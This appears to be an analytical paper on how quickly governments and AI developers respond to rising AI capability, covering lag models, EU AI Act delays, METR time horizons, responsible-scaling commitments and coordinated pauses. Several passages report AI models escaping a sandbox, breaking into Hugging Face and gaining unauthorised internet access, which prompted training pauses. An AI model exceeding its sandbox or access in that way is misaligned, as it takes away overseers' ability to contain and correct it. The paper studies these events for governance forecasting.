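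Although this looks like the reverse of a thermostat, the survey question measures something closer to people's preferred level of policy than to the gap between that level and current policy, since a person can oppose a nearby data centre just as strongly after a ban as before it. The rise shows that opinion can move quickly when an issue affects people's own neighbourhoods. It is weak evidence about demand for rules on dangerous AI models, which stayed flat over the same four months.

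Tracking changes in opinion requires repeating the same question, because figures from different polls may not be comparable. A Gallup poll in early March, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), found 71 percent opposed to local AI data centres, while Annenberg found 49 percent at about the same time. Annenberg let people answer "neither", and 30 percent did, which probably explains much of the difference.

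In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposed AI rules with randomly varied features. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over company rules, and for international over national ones, were about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. This suggests that public demand responds to perceived risk, which may rise later than the danger itself and so lengthen the total lag.

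*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. In the second wave of Annenberg's survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

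AI therefore still looks more like the less partisan issues on which Coggins and colleagues found no thermostatic response. If AI becomes a regular partisan issue, public demand for regulation could fall after a Democrat wins the presidency, even if no law has passed.

### A test of the thermostat for AI

The thermostatic model predicts that demand for regulation will fall after a major AI law passes, even if the danger does not. Surveys could test this. If demand does fall, forecasters should lower their estimate of the chance that a second, stronger law will soon follow.

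A fair test needs the same "too little or too much" question before and after the law, and enough news coverage for people to know about the law. It also needs a similar country without such a law, because alarming news could raise the preferred level at the same time and hide the effect. The samples have to be large, because with two waves the size of Annenberg's, a fall of less than about 5 points could be sampling error.

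No country seems to offer a clean version of this test yet. Lundgren and Tallberg found somewhat less support for regulation in Germany, which is covered by the EU's comprehensive AI law, than in the UK and the US, which have no equivalent. That fits the model, but they surveyed each country only once, in December 2025, and asked whether AI requires regulation, not whether it needs more. China fits the model badly, since its government already controls AI closely and public support for regulation there was among the highest of the seven countries surveyed.

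US surveys include the right question, but there is no major federal AI law whose effect on opinion they could measure. Annenberg's first wave came after California adopted its law, and a national sample of 1,300 includes too few people from any one state to measure a local effect. If Congress passes a frontier AI law, the two 2026 waves will provide a baseline.

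## The legal record of delay against the speed of AI progress

A law can take years to change what companies do, even when voters want it and politicians agree to pass it. Technology also changes faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call the *pacing problem*. Legislators often write rules for existing technology, and those rules are slow to change. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, an appeals court judged conduct from six years earlier, which it said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Scientists soon found traces of possible carcinogens in almost all food, but Congress did not revise the clause until 1996.

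### Four parts of the lag

The lag in a response function combines four delays:

L = L_notice + L_decide + L_implement + L_enforce.

Noticing is the time before officials learn that the signal has reached a given level. Deciding is the time from a law's proposal until it enters into force. Implementing is the time from then until the law's duties apply, while authorities write standards and companies prepare. Enforcing is the time it then takes to make a reluctant company comply. The sum of these times is an upper limit on the total delay because stages can overlap. For example, an agency can draft standards while legislators are still negotiating.

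Even specialists can be slow to notice AI progress. The evaluator METR measures how long a task AI models can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testing one model takes one to two weeks of work or more. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It published results from a harder set of tasks in November, so for six months one of the best-known public measures of AI progress could not clearly distinguish the strongest models.

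### The EU AI Act, from proposal to postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists later start dates for the Act's duties: February 2025 for the bans on certain uses of AI, and August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

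Duties for *high-risk systems* were to follow on 2 August 2026 for AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit checks, policing and critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI inside products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone both dates, warning of problems that "could jeopardise the effective entry into application of key provisions". According to the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main problems were delays in the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and in setting up the national bodies that were supposed to supervise them.

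*Artificial Intelligence: Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (Council of the European Union, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The amendment therefore postponed the duties by 16 and 12 months respectively. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first old deadline.

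The same amendment contains a much faster restriction. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that a ban on "nudification" followed the scandal. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

| EU rule | Months from proposal to entry into force | Further months until it applies | Total |
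|---|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | 39 | 6 | 45 |
| General-purpose models | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| High-risk, stand-alone | 39 | 40 (originally 24) | 79 |
| High-risk, inside products | 39 | 48 (originally 36) | 87 |
| Nudification ban | 8 | 4 | 12 |

For high-risk systems, implementation takes at least as long as the decision did, so an estimate that ends when the Act entered into force omits at least half of the lag. The table also leaves out the time taken to notice the problem before the proposal, and the time needed for enforcement, which has barely begun for most of these rules.

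The EU took 39 months to impose the duties and eight to postpone them. The comparison is a little unfair, since amending a law is easier than writing one, but it means a forecaster can't treat a date in a statute as fixed. The rules most relevant to catastrophe, those for general-purpose models, kept their date, so the 16-month postponement doesn't amount to 16 months of extra exposure to catastrophe.

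### How fast a government can act

Aviation regulators can act within days because existing law already allows them to ground an unsafe aircraft. Two days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, European regulators grounded the aircraft, and American regulators did the same the next day. But the first 737 MAX crash had happened more than four months earlier, in Indonesia. Almost all of the delay was in recognising that the two crashes had a common cause.

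New American laws take longer, even after a disaster. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting in July 2002, eight months after the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy. The Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation came 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and agencies then had to write many of the detailed rules.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing AI disagreed about how long an American AI rule would take to become enforceable. One estimated four to six years from the start of the process. Another replied that Congress had passed emergency bills within days after the September 2001 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither comment is strong evidence, but both could be right, because an emergency speeds up the decision far more than it speeds up hiring inspectors and writing standards.

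### Lags counted in doublings

How much a delay of several months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR tracks this with the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

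Progress used to be slower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. The table converts the two EU postponements into doublings at each rate.

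| Period | Doubling time of task length | Doublings in 12 months | Doublings in 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as measured in 2025 | 7 months | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Early 2025 | 135 days | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 4.4 |

At the current rate, task length grows tenfold in 12 months and about 22-fold in 16. At the older rate, which doubled task length every seven months, it would grow only fivefold in 16 months.

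Past delays have to be converted into doublings of task length at the rates that held at the time. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, for example, began to apply 32 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rules, and legislators added them after the release. With a doubling time of seven months for 2022 and 2023 and Greenblatt's figures after that, task length doubled about 5.4 times in those 32 months, a 43-fold increase. The current rate would give 8.9 doublings, a nearly 500-fold increase, which greatly overstates what happened. But that figure would be right for a new law that takes just as long from now on, if the current rate continues.

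### From task length to hazard

None of this gives the growth of the hazard rate. Suppose the hazard rate, h, grows as some power of task length, T:

h ∝ T^β.

If task length doubles every D months, the hazard rate doubles every D/β months. With β = 1, the hazard rate grows as fast as task length and rises tenfold during a 12-month lag. With β = 0.5, it roughly triples over the same lag. With β = 0, longer tasks don't raise the hazard rate.

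Nobody has measured β, but the earlier calculations imply values for it. The illustrative hazard path doubled every six months, which at METR's current rate corresponds to a β of 0.6. The hazard in Gan's scenario doubles every two and a quarter months on average, which corresponds to a β of 1.6. A 12-month lag lets the hazard grow fourfold in the first case and 40-fold in the second. Forecasters who agree about METR's data can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about how much the hazard grows during a year's delay. The hazard also may not follow a single power of capability, since danger could start abruptly at one level.

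Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the problem affects early doublings more than recent ones.

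The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an even wider range for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. This uncertainty doesn't affect the conversion of a legal delay into doublings, which requires only the doubling time. It would affect a legal trigger set at a particular time horizon,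 because regulators could be a year early or late without knowing it.

A more serious doubt is whether software tests track the abilities that matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, because it would divide every horizon by the same number. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. If that continues, a year's lag covers fewer doublings of practical ability than the 3.3 in the table. Epoch AI similarly warns that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically. Four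 months of data from one company is weak evidence for a slower rate, but it is enough to justify running a calculation with a slower rate.

Progress could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If the doubling time of task length halved to 1.8 months, a 12-month lag would cover 6.7 doublings. If it returned to seven months, the same lag would cover 1.7. A forecast for the next few years should probably use that whole range.

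### The cost of acting too early

Acting sooner also has risks. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma: while a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well, and by the time the effects are clear, control has become slow and expensive. The American Academy of Actuaries calls the first half of this the "information problem" and points out that regulators who rush to write rules may regulate too much or too little, or waste their effort on a technology that soon fizzles out. On this view, regulators spend part of the lag learning about the technology.

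The AI Act gives this argument some support. The 2021 proposal was not written with general-purpose models in mind. By 2026 legislators had concluded that the Act's definition of a "safety component" risked treating too many systems as high-risk and that its duty to train staff in the use of AI did not suit every company, and they changed both. An early rule can also stay in force for decades after the knowledge behind it is out of date, as the Delaney Clause did.

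But the EU delayed the high-risk rules because it was waiting for standards and supervisors, not for evidence about the dangers of AI in hiring or medical devices. More time spent studying those dangers would have produced neither. It helps to model the months in which regulators learn something, which may raise efficacy, separately from the months in which they only wait, which just let the hazard grow.

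Collingridge's dilemma is also a weaker reason to delay regulation when the risk is a catastrophe, because nobody can correct a catastrophe afterwards. Lawmakers can correct a flawed rule, as the EU did when it changed the Act's definition two years after the Act entered into force. However, a badly aimed early rule may not remove any hazard.

### Powers and reviews written in advance

Legislators can shorten the lag by deciding before the need arises. If a law already gives an agency the power to halt a dangerous model, and the agency already has staff and tests, then deciding and implementing are finished when the signal reaches the trigger. Only noticing and enforcing remain:

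L = L_notice + L_enforce.

If the legislation is already in place and the remaining steps take one month, AI advances by 0.3 of a doubling before the response takes effect. The legislative work still takes years, but it happens before the danger and no longer counts as lag. The record of slow laws therefore can't simply be turned into a forecast of slow responses, because it shows how long a response takes when nobody has prepared one.

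An estimate of catastrophe needs a separate probability that a standing power will be used, because officials may hesitate or a court may block them. Officials can also use such a power to either tighten or loosen regulation. The Omnibus, for example, allows the Commission to limit certain duties for high-risk products without a new law, provided that other EU rules protect people equally well.

Scheduled reviews shorten the lag less. If officials reconsider a rule every Δ months, the next review comes an average of Δ/2 months after a new danger appears, and Δ months at worst. An annual review therefore adds an average of six months, or 1.7 doublings at the current rate, before officials begin to decide. The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned uses, although the nudification ban followed a scandal. Reviews can also loosen a rule. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to start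 selling zero-emission vehicles by 1998, but its reviews of the order every two years led to repeated delays.

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. If they don't, r in the response function falls to zero on that date, whatever the signal. This limits the harm from regulating too early, and may persuade sceptics to accept a rule they would otherwise oppose. The risk is that a law could lapse because legislators do nothing, when their inaction would normally leave it in force. With a two-year sunset, AI would go through 6.7 doublings between votes at the current rate, so legislators would be deciding whether to renew a rule for systems very different from those they first had in mind.

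Rules written in advance also need a trigger whose meaning stays the same. In 1990 Congress imposed stricter duties on American regions the further their ozone levels exceeded the air-quality standard of the time. Seven years later the Environmental Protection Agency changed the standard, the tiers no longer fitted, and years of litigation followed. A law triggered by a 40-hour time horizon would have had the same problem when METR changed its tasks in 2026. Legislators could instead write the duty into the law and let a technical body update the test, which would keep the trigger current but give that body considerable power over when the response begins.

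## Developers' if-then commitments as step responses

Many AI developers have set their own triggers for action through *if-then commitments*, without waiting for a legislature. If a test shows that a model has a specified capability, the company must take a specified measure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its developer would have to strengthen security, control deployment and monitor use in real time.

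Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, formalised the idea of if-then commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), he argued that such commitments let companies prepare for catastrophic risks without first agreeing on whether those risks are imminent. Twelve companies had published policies of this kind by December 2025.

### Five parameters

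An if-then commitment is a step response with five parameters:

- the trigger, θ, the capability at which the measure has to be in place
- the testing interval, Δ, the longest time between two tests
- the safety margin, m, how far below θ the company acts
- the strength of the measure, r_max, the fraction of the hazard it removes
- the probability, q, that the company keeps the commitment.

With probability q, the response is r_max from the first test that finds a capability of at least θ - m. Otherwise it is zero.

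The margin m has to cover the progress made in the Δ months between tests. If capability grows by v a month, a model that falls just short of the trigger in one test can gain v × Δ before the next, so the measure arrives in time only if m is at least v × Δ. As written, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, met this condition. It set a sixfold margin in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better methods, and required a test after every fourfold increase. A model just short of the trigger in one test would therefore be at two thirds of the danger level by the next.

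The illustrative three-year hazard path shows how much each parameter matters. Suppose every developer makes the same commitment, which triggers at capability 0.5 and has an efficacy of 0.8.

| Commitment | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Continuous testing, no margin, always kept | 18.1% |
| Tests every six months | 20.6% |
| The same, with a margin of one sixth of the capability scale | 16.5% |
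| The same, with an even chance that developers keep it | 33.3% |

Testing every six months adds 2.5 points to the estimated risk of catastrophe, which a moderate margin more than offsets. Doubt about whether developers will keep the commitment adds almost 17 points.

### Three company frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

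| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; AI able to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
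| Testing interval | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for markedly riskier models | Before releases that might reach a new level | Early-warning tests, more often if progress speeds up |
| Safety margin | No fixed number | No fixed number | Alert threshold below the critical level |
| Measure | Safeguards against misuse; delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Stronger security, and a reasoned safety case before release |
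| If rivals don't comply | No promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone | May lower its requirements | Adoption may depend on what others do |

None of these texts gives a value for r_max or q. The last row is directly relevant to q because all three companies allow themselves to do less if their rivals do less.

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

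Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will wait until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor at the frontier has weak safety measures, although Anthropic would still "strongly consider" a pause.

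The total hazard is probably highest in that third case, so the written commitment is weakest when a pause would be most valuable. One company's breach can also release the others. Suppose each of three companies independently has an 80 percent chance of keeping its commitment. If a breach doesn't release the others, 80 percent of the commitments hold on average. If any breach releases all three, there is only a 51 percent chance (0.8³) that all of them hold, and otherwise none is binding. But the threat of release might deter the first breach, which would raise each company's chance above 80 percent.

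### How the commitments changed

Anthropic originally promised more. In 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

The testing rules changed first. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days past the three-month limit, and extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. At METR's current rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles 0.8 times in three months and 1.7 times in six. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, because it could not confidently predict with its techniques how much a model would gain from further scaling. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint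 for further study, because it had decided that the ability, at the level first considered, did not call for the stronger safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It argued that if careful companies stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

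It had also become hard to tell whether the trigger had been met. Earlier that month, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The current threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if it doubles the pace of AI progress and seems likely to accelerate it further. METR's range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, includes values below and above a doubling, although METR used a different baseline. In July, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress steady.

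These changes loosened the commitment to pause, but others made the company easier to monitor. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of them. A forecaster should lower q for a pause without assuming the rest of the policy has weakened.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their rules more flexible. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of a model that still rated Critical after safeguards. OpenAI added the clause about rivals in 2025. Google DeepMind at first aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Later versions of its framework have no such fixed schedule, but version 3.0 covers more dangers, including harmful manipulation.

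### What the companies did in 2026

| Action | Cause |
|---|---|
| OpenAI strengthens safeguards for its Astra model (September) | Written trigger |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Incident |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | Incident |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks (announced 30 November) | Neither |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. The written trigger led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and it released the model.

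The pauses had other causes. The August pause, which Heath reported, came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI announced the pause as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

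OpenAI's September pause, its second in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited internet access. The incidents led OpenAI to propose a new written condition during the pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

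Both of OpenAI's pauses responded to misbehaviour inside the company, which is an earlier signal than the deaths or property damage that trigger most legal reporting duties. A forecaster could model the pauses as step responses to near misses. Such responses would still fail if no near miss came before a catastrophe, or if one did and nobody noticed it.

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and no threshold in its policy required it. Amodei (2026), as quoted by StanislavKrym in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the leading companies are. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its capabilities research. That is about a twentieth of the nine-month lag on research models that the AI Futures Project proposed as a government rule.

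The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Much of the difference is probably because smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at other companies continue. On the illustrative hazard path, moving the whole curve three days later lowers the probability of catastrophe within 36 months from 50 to 49.6 percent. This excludes any benefit from the security and alignment work itself. Amodei's description can still be fair, since six weeks is a large part of one company's lead even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

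### When companies stop being careful

With a step, linear or saturating response, delayed or not, a stronger signal never brings a weaker response. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* why this assumption may be wrong for companies that care only about profit.

In their model, two companies each choose a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (a race). A safety level, representing alignment research or institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a race. While the more capable company's AI is above the safety level, by a distance D, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. As with Gan's state hazard, existing AI systems stay risky during a pause, in this case until the safety level catches up.

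When the companies are tied, the cautious equilibrium is

- D below 0: race
- D equal to 0: advance at the speed of safety, g
- D between 0 and a cutoff, D̄: pause
- D above D̄: race.

The companies are cautious only between the safety level and D̄. Slightly above the safety level, a short pause gives them a long period of safe profits. Far above it, they would have to give up growth for years while still exposed to disaster, and might not survive to reach the safe period, so they do better to take their profits while they can.

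The cutoff is easy to calculate if the hazard rate is the same at every distance above the safety level. Let λ be that rate per year, δ the yearly rate at which companies discount future profits, α the proportional gain in profit from a year of a company's own full-speed progress, and β the loss from a year of its rival's. Racing forever is worth

1 / (δ - α + β + λ)

times current yearly profit. If safety needs w years to catch up, waiting is worth

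1/(δ + λ) + e^(-(δ + λ)w) × [1/(δ - g(α - β)) - 1/(δ + λ)].

The companies wait as long as the second value is at least as high as the first. The results below use the invented values δ = 0.3, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and g = 0.5.

| Hazard above the safety level, per year | Longest wait that tied companies accept | Longest detection lag at which joint restraint lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | None |
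| 6% | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 8% | 12 months | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 2.8 years | Any |

Companies are therefore more patient when the technology is more dangerous, but they give up when they fall further behind on safety. If the hazard rate also rises with D, they stop being careful when the danger is greatest. On the illustrative path, the probability of catastrophe is 18.1 percent if a step response starts in month 18 and lasts, and 38.2 percent if developers abandon it in month 30.

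With these values, companies always race if the hazard is below 5 percent a year. Between 5 and 10 percent, both restraint and an all-out race are equilibria, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. Above 10 percent, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A forecaster who estimates a hazard between 5 and 10 percent therefore needs a probability for each outcome.

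The detection lag in the last column is how long a company can hide its progress from its rival. A company that races secretly builds a lead before its rival can respond, so a longer lag makes secret racing more advantageous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in companies, such as METR's, could shorten the lag.

The model has only two companies, and their safety work can't make the safety level rise faster. Companies would find restraint easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. No real company has yet followed the on-and-off pattern. But competition can weaken a commitment before anyone has to honour it. Anthropic dropped its pledge on the grounds that pausing alone would leave less careful rivals in front.

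### Pausing together

A coordinated pause is meant to remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing first. Under a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed in 2023, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant work, and the other developers pause theirs once notified. Each resumes only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. It is a step response with one trigger for the whole industry, so its lag includes the time needed to notify the other developers and check that they have paused.

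Company leaders moved towards this idea in 2026 without adopting it. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting Altman discussed a voluntary pause that OpenAI would take jointly with rival laboratories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for laboratories to act collectively and for governments to change incentives and make monitoring easier. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, modelled loosely on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, its conditions were that the leading laboratories take part and can credibly show that they have slowed down.

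The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. Whatever the motive, the conditions match the theory's prediction that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress.

### Whether voluntary steps deserve credit

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, accepts the temporary slowdowns as a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

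The written policies give critics some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company frameworks and found a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could promise much more without going beyond commitments that already exist. However, the scores measure what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

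Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but it has no test or stated threshold.

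Defenders of these commitments can point to GovAI's observation that voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies may have saved legislators time by working out tests and safeguards in advance. Companies can also respond to dangers that no policy mentioned, as OpenAI did twice in 2026.

The critics are more convincing about how much hazard the pauses removed, since the longest lasted only weeks and covered one company, but the defenders have a stronger argument about safeguards, which a company can strengthen without losing much ground to its rivals. A modeller should therefore use separate values of q and r_max for safeguards and pauses, with a fairly high q for safeguards against misuse and a low q for any pause long enough to let a rival overtake.

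## Whether responses fade, persist or ratchet upward

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 ended within weeks. Laws can fade too, once the alarm that produced them passes and inspectors move on to other work. In most of the earlier calculations, a response stays at full strength once it starts. Dropping that assumption can raise the estimated risk by more than 20 percentage points.

### Decay, ratchet and hysteresis

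Under *decay*, the response loses a fixed fraction of its strength each month. If it starts in month t0 and halves every T months,

r(t) = r_max × 2^(-(t - t0)/T).

A 12-month half-life means losing 5.6 percent a month, and a six-month half-life means losing 10.9 percent.

A *ratchet* can tighten but never loosens, so its strength is the highest that the signal has called for so far:

r(t) = the largest value of f(s(u)) for any time u up to t,

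where f is the ordinary response function.

With *hysteresis*, the response switches on when the signal rises to θ_on and switches off only when the signal falls below a lower level, θ_off. A government might impose controls once half the public is alarmed and keep them until fewer than a fifth are.

A ratchet or hysteresis rule differs from a plain step only if the signal that triggers the policy can fall. AI capability rarely falls, so a law tied to it stays in force under any of these rules unless somebody repeals it. Incident counts and public concern do fall, so the choice of rule can matter for laws tied to them.

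### What a half-life does to the estimate

On the illustrative three-year path, a step response with an efficacy of 0.8 starts in month 18 without a lag. If it then decays, the share of the cumulative hazard that remains is

R = 1 - 0.8 × ∫ from 18 to 36 of 2^(-(t - 18)/T) × (ln 2 / 378) × 2^(t/6) dt.

The integral is 0.464 for a 12-month half-life and 0.264 for a six-month one, so R is 0.629 or 0.789.

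| Half-life of the response | Hazard removed in month 36 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 80% | 18.1% |
| 24 months | 48% | 28.9% |
| 12 months | 28% | 35.3% |
| 6 months | 10% | 42.1% |
| 3 months | 1% | 46.8% |

Responses that fade with a 12-month half-life therefore raise the estimated risk of catastrophe slightly more than a 12-month lag, which gave 33.7 percent. Similarly, in Beckage and colleagues' climate simulations, behaviour that people could easily reverse hardly changed warming.

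The six-month half-life is a special case because the hazard rate also doubles every six months. The amount removed each month is

0.8 × 2^(-(t - 18)/6) × h0(18) × 2^((t - 18)/6) = 0.8 × h0(18),

or 0.81 percentage points, from month 18 to the end. Meanwhile, the hazard rate without a response rises from 1.0 to 8.1 percent a month, so the remaining hazard rate rises from 0.2 to 7.3 percent. With a longer half-life, the response removes more hazard each month, though a falling share of the total. With a shorter one, even the amount it removes shrinks.

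The decay rule can also represent a law that keeps its full strength until legislators repeal it. If the chance of repeal is 5.6 percent each month, the law's expected strength halves every 12 months. The average probability of catastrophe is then 34.0 percent, close to the 35.3 percent for steady fading. But the law has a 35 percent chance of lasting to the end, in which case the risk is 18.1 percent. If legislators repeal it early, the risk is near 50 percent.

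### Renewal by fresh incidents

New incidents can revive a fading response. If incidents in months 24 and 30 restore a response with a six-month half-life to full strength, the probability of catastrophe falls from 42.1 to 29.6 percent. When incidents come at random, M months apart on average, the long-run average strength is

r_max / (1 + 0.69 × M/T).

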